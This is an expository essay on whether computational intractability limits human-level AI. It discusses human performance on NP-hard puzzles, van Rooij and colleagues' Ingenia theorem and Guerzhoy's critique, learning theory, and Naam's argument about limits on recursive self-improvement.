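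Kwisthout and van Rooij add that "approximate" has several meanings. An answer can be nearly as good as the best one, it can resemble the best one, or it can come from a method that usually finds the best one. In the lamp example, the first two meanings give different results. The best explanation is a blown bulb and no power cut. "A power cut and a blown bulb" matches it on one of the two hypotheses but has a probability of only 1%, while "a power cut and no blown bulb" matches it on neither and has a probability of 27%.

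Hard problems also differ in how closely they can be approximated. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and a polynomial-time method can get as close to the best value as you like. But no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a rough approximation of the largest clique in a network unless P = NP.

Programmers who build these models can reasonably answer that their approximate methods run fast and give good results. Kwisthout and colleagues don't dispute this, but explain that the methods succeed on the inputs for which the problem is easy, so a complete theory must specify those inputs.

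Suppose several background facts are unknown, and you want the explanation that is best in the largest number of possible worlds, meaning combinations of those facts. You can sample some worlds at random, find the best explanation in each and take a majority vote. If one explanation is best in 90% of worlds, a vote over nine samples is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If it beats a single rival by only 51% to 49%, you need about 13,500 samples to keep the error rate below 1%. The number of samples needed grows as the inverse square of the margin, and with n unknown true-or-false facts the margin can be as small as about one in 2ⁿ. Finding the best explanation within each world must also be tractable, which again depends on the treewidth.

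A brain that samples may not need to calculate probabilities. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under standard assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are intractable to compute. So hardness results about calculating probabilities don't automatically apply to a brain that only draws samples.

This dispute matters more for psychology than for forecasts of AI, because neither explanation requires the brain to solve an intractable problem. People may approximate successfully because everyday inputs are easy, or they may follow rules of thumb that only loosely resemble the probabilistic model. Computers can take advantage of the same easy inputs or follow the same rules.

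### Delivery rounds

Experiments with NP-hard puzzles allow a more direct comparison. Psychologists have often used the travelling salesman problem, because people can look for the shortest round trip by drawing a line through dots on a screen. With 10 dots there are 181,440 possible round trips, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶.

In 1996 James MacGregor and Tom Ormerod tested people on rounds of 10 and 20 points. Most of their rounds were close to the shortest known, and on average they were shorter than 99.9% of random ones. They were also much shorter than those produced by three well-known computer heuristics. A puzzle's difficulty depended on how many points lay inside the outer boundary, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points, and not on the total number. The shortest round visits the points on this boundary in order. MacGregor and Ormerod proposed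 that people start from the boundary and then fit in the interior points.

Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, measured how long people took to solve puzzles with 10 to 120 points, in steps of 10. The time grew in proportion, or nearly in proportion, to the number of points. Over the same range, the number of possible round trips grows from 181,440 to about 10¹⁹⁶.

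The NP-hard task is to find the shortest round every time. People usually find a good one, so their performance does not show that they solve an NP-hard problem in linear time. Finding a good round is tractable when the points lie on a flat surface. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found polynomial-time methods that come within any chosen percentage of the shortest length. Specialised programs can also find the shortest round, and prove that it is the shortest, for far more than 120 points.

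People seem to break the puzzle into parts. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants divided sets of points into clusters and also drew rounds through the same sets. In 52% of trials, the round followed the person's own clusters perfectly. This divide-and-conquer strategy, similar to ones programmers use, replaces one large search with several small ones but can miss the best round.

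### Packing a knapsack

How well people solve the knapsack problem depends strongly on the puzzle. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 participants eight knapsack puzzles with 10 or 12 items each. Participants had two attempts at each puzzle and up to four minutes per attempt. They found the best set of items in 37.4% of attempts, but the success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest puzzle to 74% on the easiest.

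The participants tried an average of 14 sets out of about 1,400 ways to fill the knapsack, and they did not choose these sets at random. Random search would have found the best set only about 10% of the time. The participants' answers were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack.

Murawski and Bossaerts then looked for a measure of difficulty that explained the success rates. The simplest computer method is the greedy algorithm, which adds the items with the most value per unit of weight until nothing else fits. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and there is one 6-kilogram item worth $9 and two 5-kilogram items worth $7 each. The greedy algorithm takes the $9 item and has no room for another, although the other two are worth $14 together. The Sahni-k algorithm fixes this by trying every set of k items as a starting point and filling the remaining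 space greedily. Here k = 1 is enough, because starting with either $7 item leads to the other. The number of starting sets rises quickly with k, and for 12 items there are 12 sets of one but 495 sets of four.

People succeeded less often on puzzles that needed a higher k. They also tended to begin greedily and then swap items to improve the result. But their success was not significantly related to the size of the table that dynamic programming, another standard method, would need. Computers can easily solve these puzzles with dynamic programming, but the first puzzle takes about 109 bits of memory, far more than people can hold in mind. So a puzzle that is easy for a computer can be hard for people because they lack the memory.

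Answers to the hardest puzzles were closer to the maximum value than those to the easier ones. People can apparently get very close to the maximum value on puzzles where they rarely find the best set, so missing it may matter little in practice. This relationship is uncertain because there were only eight puzzles.

### The same measures of hardness for people and computers

The Sahni-k measure applies only to knapsack puzzles. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested measures that apply to many NP-complete problems. Each participant answered 64 or 72 yes-or-no questions of one kind:

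- **Travelling salesman:** is there a path through these 20 cities no longer than a given length? (85% correct)
- **3-SAT:** can you set five switches so that every light bulb turns on? (87% correct)
- **Knapsack:** can you reach a given value with these six items? (83% correct, in an experiment that the group had published in 2021)

One measure of difficulty comes from the study of random puzzles. In 3-SAT, each bulb is a condition on three of the switches. With few bulbs, almost any setting works, and with very many, the conditions usually contradict each other. About half of random puzzles have a solution in a narrow range between these extremes, and computer programs take longest there. People also had the most trouble in this range. The group estimated that the odds of a correct answer were about eight times lower than elsewhere for the travelling salesman, five times lower for 3-SAT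 and four times lower for the knapsack. In the two tasks where people could choose how long to take, they also spent more time on these puzzles.

A second measure, calculated for each puzzle, is the distance between the target and the best possible result. If the shortest path is 100 kilometres long, it is easy to say whether there is one under 150 kilometres, but hard to say whether there is one under 101. This distance accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesman puzzles, 47% between knapsack puzzles and 17% between 3-SAT puzzles. The 3-SAT figure is hard to interpret because the measure was zero for every puzzle that had a solution, so it partly reflected whether the right answer was yes.

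People found even puzzles with no solution easier when the target was far out of reach. Someone who tried combinations until time ran out would find all such puzzles equally hard, so the participants must have ruled out many combinations at once, as good computer programs do.

These experiments show that the same puzzles tend to be hard for people and computers, but they don't show that human effort grows exponentially with puzzle size. Franco and colleagues used small puzzles and kept the size of each kind fixed. Five switches have only 32 settings, which a laptop can check in a tiny fraction of a second, while participants took a minute on average. *Tractability and the computational mind* also reports an exception to the pattern, a case of reasoning about other people in which human difficulty does not match computational difficulty.

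### Could people have some other advantage?

Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they could, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers, but people are much worse at factoring than computers are. He doubts that an unaided person can even solve every problem in P. Testing whether a large number is prime is in P, for example, but few people could do it in their heads.

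He describes two ways people might still be hard to imitate. One is that human abilities such as writing poetry could be unrelated to NP-complete problems, so that a fast solution to either would not help with the other. In that case, no polynomial-time method could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be a problem in NP. This is possible, but the NP-hardness of planning or explanation isn't evidence for it.

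The other possibility is that people are better at special cases with some large-scale pattern. If you have 1,001 pigeons and 1,000 holes, you can see that two pigeons must share a hole. In 2011 Aaronson observed that standard satisfiability programs would try arrangements one by one, taking a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. But other programs can count the pigeons, so this is a weakness of one family of methods. Aaronson also suggested that people might be better at designing faster algorithms. AI models have now found faster algorithms too, including the one for 3SUM.

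A task's NP-hardness therefore doesn't show that brains can do something computers can't. Brain-level AI doesn't have to solve the hard cases if people fail on them too. When people solve the everyday cases, a physical process in their brains does it in the time they take, and an ordinary computer can probably imitate that process efficiently unless the process relies on the exotic physics that Penrose and others have proposed. Current AI systems don't work by exhaustive search. Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, points out that neither running nor training a large language model involves a combinatorial explosion, so the practical question is whether it runs fast enough.

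Finding the brain's methods may still be an intractable problem. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, examine three theories of how the mind avoids intractable calculations: it makes the best use of limited resources, it has a toolbox of simple rules, or it consists of many specialised modules. Each theory assumes that evolution found the right strategies, rules or modules, and Rich and colleagues argue that this only moves the intractability to evolution. Evolution did produce human brains, so finding methods that work well enough was not impossible, though it may have taken an enormous amount of trial and error. AI developers face a similar search, which they usually carry out by training a system on data, and some critics argue that this learning problem is also intractable.

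## Is it intractable to learn human behaviour from data?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most direct attempt to draw a conclusion about AI from complexity theory, with a theorem published in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program behaves as people do. But they claim that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search is intractable even with perfect data and any learning method, present or future. Gil Kalai similarly suggested that a compact program for imitating a brain might exist but take exponential resources to find.

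### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw samples from a distribution of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. A string of n bits describes the situation, and a string of m bits describes the behaviour. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, the set Bₛ contains those that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, at most K bits long, for which

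Pr( A(s) is in Bₛ ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random behaviour would be human-like, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Ingenia only has to succeed with some probability δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny and can shrink as n grows, but only polynomially, so 1/n² is acceptable but 1/2ⁿ is not. The limit K stands for the storage available for the program.

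For a toy version, let n = 3. The three bits record whether someone has asked you a question, whether a baby is asleep nearby and whether the room is noisy. Two more bits encode the behaviour: say nothing, whisper, speak normally or shout. Suppose people say nothing unless someone asks them a question. When asked, they whisper if the baby is asleep; otherwise, they speak normally in a quiet room and shout in a noisy one. One of the four behaviours is human-like in each situation, so chance is 25%. If the eight situations are equally common, a program that follows these rules scores 100%. Nobody has asked a question in four of the eight situations, so a program that never says anything scores 50%, which already counts as success.

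If each situation is described by three bits, Ingenia can collect an example of every situation and store the answers. With 100 bits (n = 100), there are about 10³⁰ situations, too many to collect, so the program has to exploit some pattern.

Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, and a suitable program certainly exists. This program can also be assumed to run in polynomial time, so the theorem still applies if every human ability is tractable, as the tractable cognition thesis holds. Real developers have messier data and must meet higher standards, so the paper presents the difficulty of Ingenia's task as a lower bound on the difficulty of theirs.

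### The proof

The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is a translation of the usual kind, and it starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw samples that each consist of a string x of n bits and a single bit y, and you know that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

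The task is to decide which case holds. For n = 100 and c = 1/2, one case has a program that is always right, and the other has only programs that are right at most 50.1% of the time. Telling them apart is hard because you have only the samples, and there are about 2ᵏ programs to consider.

Now suppose that someone has a polynomial-time learning method for AI-by-Learning. It would solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

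1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K = k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is 1/2.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the distribution and take the program it produces.
3. Test that program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program is clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

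If a perfect program exists, the learning method must sometimes find a program that beats chance, and running it many times makes at least one success almost certain. For example, a method that works once in 100 runs has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. If no short program beats chance noticeably, the method can't produce one, so the test in step 3 will find nothing better than guessing. Either way, the answer is very probably right, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

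But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which follows from a theorem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. Theorists already knew many cases in which it is NP-hard to find a rule of one prescribed form. Whether the difficulty remains when the learner may output any efficient program had been an open question since about 1990, and Hirahara answered it. Ker-I Ko had shown that no proof that works equally well with every oracle could settle the question. Hirahara's proof gets around this obstacle, which also blocks diagonalization for P versus NP.

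Although van Rooij and colleagues call the task "provably infeasible", their result depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara's translation uses random bits, so a fast learning method would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Most theorists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that situations of realistic complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but NP-hardness doesn't imply this.

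### Their conclusions about AI

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes from the theorem that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it. It calls today's systems "decoys" that seem human-like because people test them too gently. It extends the conclusion to language, reasoning and perception, since each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. It also rules out building the abilities one at a time, because a tractable way to build and combine the parts would be a tractable way to build the whole.

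They argue, more modestly, that companies that call artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable should have a search method that provably finishes in a realistic time, and that nobody has one. This is correct, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Most forecasters claim only that success is likely, which doesn't require a guarantee.

### All distributions, or the human one?

The proof applies the learning method to whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and that distribution may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 fails. The proof does succeed if the method has to learn "regardless of the distribution", as the original paper's appendix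 requires. But the theorem is then about a machine that can learn any pattern a short, fast program could produce, which is much more powerful than Ingenia needs. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026.

The theorem shows, given its assumption, that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method. To conclude that human behaviour is intractable to learn, one would have to show that every fast method fails on the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy compares this inference to calling a specific logical formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Some formulas can be solved in polynomial time, such as those in which each condition involves only two variables.

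Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that machines can learn. One is classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs labelled by what they show. The formal problem places almost no restriction on the distribution, so one could substitute "photograph" for "situation" and "label" for "behaviour" and conclude that nobody can train a system to do this. Yet in 2012 a neural network chose the right label out of 1,000 about 60% of the time. A defender could reply that ImageNet is a narrow task with pictures of limited size. But Guerzhoy's simpler example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, is easy for pictures of any size, and the proof would imply that it is intractable too.

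There is a further problem with applying the theorem to human behaviour alone, which can't be intractable to learn in the formal sense. A problem counts as tractable if a polynomial-time method for solving it exists, even if nobody knows the method. The theorem assumes that some program A generates human-like behaviour, so there is a very fast "learning method" for this one distribution, which ignores the data and prints A. Nobody can use this method, because nobody knows A, but its existence is enough to make the problem tractable. An intractability theorem therefore has to cover a whole family of distributions, and applying it to AI would require an explanation of why a developer needs a method that works for all of them. How much computation it takes to find A is still a good question, but the answer has to be a number.

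The standard for success is also so low that a one-line program solves the formal version of AI-by-Learning for human conversation. Suppose the situations are typed conversations and each behaviour is a reply of up to 100 characters. By the rough figures used earlier for the lookup table, a random string of that length has a chance of about 10⁻¹²⁰ of being plausible English. A program could always reply "Sorry, could you explain what you mean?" A person might well say this in at least one conversation in a hundred, so the program beats chance by almost a full percentage point however long the conversations get. Van Rooij and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that existing AI systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem". The hard distributions are those in which no such stock answer works and the right answers look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule.

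Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, because the theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn. He doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is feasible, and he agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

### Is human behaviour almost arbitrary?

The theorem might still apply if human behaviour were so varied that learning it was about as hard as learning an arbitrary pattern. But human behaviour appears highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, people mostly write grammatical sentences, and the scenes they respond to consist of objects with edges and surfaces. The proof requires that a fast program can generate the samples, but this excludes very little. Guerzhoy points out that it allows even distributions full of ungrammatical strings that no one would write.

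A more promising version starts from the fact that people can follow any instructions with pencil and paper. Samples of human behaviour could then include the output of any program, even one whose output is unlearnable. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum essay, describes an example. Someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a 100-bit string. For each new random string, they report whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, they report "odd" for a string that begins 10110.

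Gradient descent trains a neural network by making many small changes to its internal numbers, each of which slightly reduces its errors. This works only if partly right programs make fewer errors than wrong ones, and in the parity game they don't. A program that has found every secret position but one is still right only half the time, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Simple algebra can solve the puzzle, since each answer gives an equation about the secret positions and a little over 100 answers are usually enough. But if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the equations contradict one another, and cryptographers assume no fast method exists.

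Guerzhoy has several answers to this version. Working memory is limited, so people usually write down the intermediate steps of long procedures, and data that include these steps are easier to learn from. The complicated algorithms people follow are mostly known ones for which code already exists. Finally, a learning problem can be impossible simply because someone has hidden the crucial information, which has little to do with intelligence. For example, no one could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key.

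His last answer seems decisive for brain-level AI. Other people can't work out the secret positions or the secret key by watching either, so a machine that fails to do so is no worse than a person. If the machine knows the secret, it can apply it as easily as a person can. A defender can make human behaviour "almost arbitrary" only by including patterns that people can't learn.

Children provide further evidence, since they learn to behave like the people around them from a limited number of examples. If cognition is computation, which is a premise of the paper, a child's brain uses a learning method that works on this distribution. But the child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. This shows why the starting point matters so much.

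### Inductive bias

Every learning method has an inductive bias, meaning that it favours some patterns over others. Without one, a learner can't infer anything about new cases from examples. Suppose three yes-or-no facts describe a situation, so that eight situations are possible. There are 256 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to all eight. A learner that has seen the right answer for seven of them has ruled out all but two assignments, which differ only on the eighth. Averaged over all 256 possibilities, no method predicts that last answer better than a coin toss. A method does better only if it favours the kinds of pattern that occur in the world.

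The convolutional network that did well on ImageNet in 2012 had such a bias in its design. It looked for the same small features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Guerzhoy argues that any repaired version of the theorem would have to show that no available bias suits human behaviour. He accepts that developers might never find a good enough one, but nobody has proved that they can't.

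*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) goes further and suggests that assuming P ≠ NP may beg the question. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP. This argument overlooks the simplest explanation, that producing such creatures isn't intractable. Evolution also worked on one problem of fixed size, so its success doesn't bear on whether P = NP.

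### Earlier results on learning

Theorists knew long before 2024 that no fast method can learn everything. In 1984 Leslie Valiant gave the first widely used definition of a learnable class of patterns. A class is learnable if a single method can take random examples of any pattern in the class and, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a program that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. The method must work for every distribution of examples and run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

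This definition separates the number of examples a learner needs from the computation needed to use them. Suppose some program of at most K bits fits the pattern perfectly. Any program of that length that agrees with

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples is then good enough, apart from a negligible rounding. For K = 1,000 and ε and δ both 1%, that is about 70,000 examples. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, but one that is wrong more than 1% of the time has a chance of less than 10⁻³⁰⁵ of matching all 70,000. Doubling the length of the program only doubles the number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues include the number of samples among the resources that would become astronomical, but in Perfect-vs-Chance the samples are not the obstacle. What may take exponential time is finding a program that agrees with them.

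Valiant already noted that if certain codes are secure, some patterns that a fast program can produce are not learnable. Guerzhoy observes that with an arbitrary distribution, the Ingenia Theorem amounts to much the same thing. Hirahara's result is an advance on Valiant's remark because it relies on NP-hardness instead of the security of codes, but it is not a finding about people.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published another famous hardness result in 1989, about training a neural network with only three nodes. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Two of the nodes look at the network's inputs, and the third combines their answers. With two inputs, the examples are like black and white dots on a sheet of paper, and each of the first two nodes is like a straight line across it. In the simplest case, the network has to place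 the two lines so that all the black dots, and no white ones, are on the correct side of both. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights classify every example correctly is NP-complete as the number of inputs grows, although the same question is tractable for a single node.

Since then developers have trained networks with billions of weights. This is possible partly because the theorem is about perfectly fitting any set of examples, including ones designed to cause trouble, in a network with no spare capacity. Blum and Rivest themselves described a case where training is hard for one network but easier for a more powerful one. A large network usually has a vast number of weight settings that fit the data well, and gradient descent only has to reach one of them. Developers also accept some errors and choose designs that suit their data. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post,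 similarly objects to intractability arguments in general because a particular problem may have regularities to exploit, or people may find a way to avoid solving it.

None of this fully explains why training works as well as it does. Researchers still lack a theory that predicts, from a description of the data, how much computation a network will need to learn it. Particular abilities could therefore still prove intractable to learn, but the evidence for that would have to come from experiments.

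### Do rigorous tests expose the errors?

In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the conclusion in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without discussing Guerzhoy's critique. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In Radboud University's press release about the paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources companies "won't even be able to get close".

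The paper concedes in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks", and that the theorem excludes only success "in a domain-general sense". This limit makes the claim easier to reconcile with what AI systems can do but harder to test, because a defender can call any task well-circumscribed once a machine has mastered it.

The 2024 paper made the more definite prediction that rigorous and unbiased tests would quickly show AI systems behaving in a qualitatively different way from people, and that their errors "cannot be contained to be small". It also said that AI will be "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because if situations are described by 100 bits, a system that is right in 99.999% of them is still wrong in about 10²⁵. The prediction is interesting only if it means that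 AI systems make errors in a large share of the situations people handle easily.

Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies of speech recognition and language in which systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more strictly. These failures are evidence about the systems tested. But the prediction also covers every system that developers could build in the next few decades, and one system's failure can't show that its successors will fail in the same way.

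A stricter test also lowers the score of any test-taker who makes occasional slips. A test-taker who answers correctly 97% of the time, and whose slips are random, would get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). People make slips too, so the fair comparison is with people who take the same test.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give three reasons to distrust exams altogether: models have seen some test questions during training, some tests are badly made, and companies tune their systems to score well. These complaints are reasonable, but they mean only that the exams fail to show a system is human-like, not that the system makes large errors. Landgrebe and Smith argue against AGI without relying on NP-hardness, on the grounds that human behaviour comes from a complex system that no achievable model can capture in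 an open-ended environment.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) rejects validating a system by how well it matches benchmarks derived from human data. On this view, a high score wouldn't show that a machine thinks as people do. That is a fair point about explaining the mind, but it doesn't exempt the Ingenia Theorem from tests of behaviour, because AI-by-Learning is itself a problem about behaviour, and its formula contains nothing about how the program works inside. Brain-level AI also concerns performance. In one respect it requires less than AI-by-Learning, because a machine that plays excellent chess doesn't have to choose moves that a person might choose.

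An earlier prediction of this kind failed quickly. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got wrong continuations. They argued that no model trained only on text could solve the problem. Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3, a larger model released the same year, could do such sums. He classifies their argument as a learnability argument, and finds that many other sceptical arguments about language models also rest on the claim that no feasible amount of data would be enough.

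Such claims could still be right about some abilities, even if no theorem supports them. An ability can be learnable in principle, but as the remaining errors get rarer, removing them can become so expensive that developers stop before they reach human reliability.

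## Do steep cost curves stop machines in practice?

Some critics argue that most worthwhile problems get so much harder with size that even a vast increase in computation yields only a small gain in ability. They therefore expect machine intelligence to stall and never get far ahead of the people who build it.

### Naam's argument

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made this case in 2014, in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He was responding to the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines suddenly became far more capable than people. Naam compared this with computational chemistry, where simulating molecules is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a problem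 of size N, and he thought designing minds was probably a problem of this kind.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes Naam's best-known figure. Naam argues that if the work of designing a mind of intelligence N grows as N², an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The calculation seems to be that an AI with twice the team's ability can do twice the design work, which yields √2, or about 1.41, times as much intelligence. Dividing 1.41 by the AI's own level of 2 gives about 70%.

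This is a mistake, because Naam has already assumed that the team, at level 1, managed to build an AI at level 2. If the AI does twice as much design work as the team did, it should reach √2 times the team's result, which is 2.83, or 141% of its own level. (It could also copy itself and get 100%, as Gwern points out.)

The argument survives the correction in a weaker form. Naam's second post used a reader's spreadsheet, in which a mind at level 1 can again build one at level 2. If every generation has the same time and the same computers, and does design work in proportion to its intelligence, then a mind at level N can build one at level N′, where

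N′² = 4N.

Each generation is better than the last, but the gains shrink and the levels never pass 4. If the cost grows as eᴺ instead of N², they never pass about 3.15. The table also covers the case where computation doubles with each generation.

| Generation | Cost N², same computers | Cost N², computers double | Cost eᴺ, same computers | Cost eᴺ, computers double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
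| 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.69 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 8 | 2.99 | 4.61 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 16 | 3.10 | 5.61 |

So the ceiling comes mostly from holding the hardware fixed. Naam said that his curves left out general hardware progress, but that is a large omission. If computing power keeps doubling, a computing requirement that grows as N² doesn't slow the process at all, and even one that grows exponentially allows steady gains.

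The philosopher David Chalmers considered the opposite assumption, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom*, a forum essay, models this as exponential growth. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and it isn't clear what a unit of intelligence would be. Hertling (2014), replying to Naam in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, which depends on a chain of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

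Naam's calculation also starts with an AI that is already more intelligent than its designers. It concerns how far machines could get beyond the human level, and is not evidence that brain-level AI is unaffordable.

### From hard problems to small consequences

Gwern reconstructs a more general argument from Naam's posts and similar ones:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse, including planning routes, proving theorems and playing Go.
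2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, so do all of them together.
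8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts the argument's logic but thinks each of its first five premises is questionable or false. The seventh premise also looks questionable, because a million copies of a competent engineer could change an economy even if none of them could solve a problem too hard for a person.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, drew a similar conclusion about mathematics. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers, so people who can push forward the boundary of such problems need never fear a lack of work. He named chess and Go as the most impressive things machines had done. Gwern observes that those games are also intractable, or thought to be, on boards of unlimited size. Yet machines play them far better than people do.

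*“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, uses the same idea to argue against fear of superintelligent machines. It argues that the hardness of natural problems will limit any AI, however clever, just as it limits people. This is true of any problem that is hard on the inputs the AI actually meets. But the essay's examples are the delivery round, satisfiability and the knapsack, which are the NP-hard problems that computers handle best.

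### Satisfiability in practice

A well-known cartoon in Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on NP-completeness shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find a fast method, but neither can a long line of famous people. The moral was that you should give up once you have proved a problem NP-complete. Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that such a proof is now "a starting point to try other approaches", because good tools can often solve practical cases or come close to solving them.

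The standard method for satisfiability is conflict-driven clause learning. A program guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values must follow, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it traces the cause and adds a condition that rules it out.

For example, suppose you are choosing guests for a party. If Ann comes, Bob and Cat must come too, but Bob and Cat can't both come. A program that has already chosen whether to invite each of 50 other guests tries inviting Ann and reaches a contradiction. A simple search would undo that choice and carry on, but it could repeat the mistake for each of the 2⁵⁰ combinations of the other guests. A program that learns from conflicts finds that the contradiction doesn't depend on the other guests, adds the condition "Ann doesn't come", and never tries inviting her again.

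Some very large problems can be solved quickly. Gwern cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, who translated planning puzzles into satisfiability. One puzzle about satellites became a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million conditions, and the number of possible assignments has about six million digits. His planner solved it in 14.5 seconds, excluding the translation, without undoing a single guess.

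But a similar program can get stuck on a random formula with only a few hundred variables if the formula falls in the narrow range between too few conditions and too many, where people also struggle most. So the number of variables is a poor guide to how much computation a formula needs. Formulas that come from planning or from checking computer chips have a lot of structure that the programs exploit, although theorists can't fully explain why this works so well. *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), a post on a complexity blog, even claims that most instances of NP-complete problems are easy.

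This is Gwern's reply about average cases, and it is convincing for satisfiability. It may not hold for other tasks, and finding out requires running the programs on each kind of problem.

### Nearly the best round

Approximation has worked equally well. By 2007, according to Gwern, programs had found a round trip through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. The number of possible round trips has more than 11 million digits. Programs have found the exact shortest round trip for as many as 85,900 points.

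Researchers can prove that a round is within 0.0474% of the best without knowing the best. The method starts with a circle centred on each city, sized so that no two circles overlap. The traveller must cover at least the circle's radius to reach each city and the same distance again to leave it, so every round is at least twice as long as the sum of the radii. If the radii add up to 480 kilometres, no round is shorter than 960, so one of 1,000 kilometres is at most about 4% too long. Programs choose the circles to make this lower limit as high as possible, then add more elaborate constraints to raise it further.

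Approximation also has limits. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026), another post on Fortnow's blog, gives one for the problem of placing the fewest cameras at street corners so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. Even if no more than three streets meet at any corner, a polynomial-time method that always exceeded the minimum by at most some fixed percentage below 1/144 (about 0.69%) would prove that P = NP. But this limit too concerns the worst case, and 1% too many cameras would matter little to most towns.

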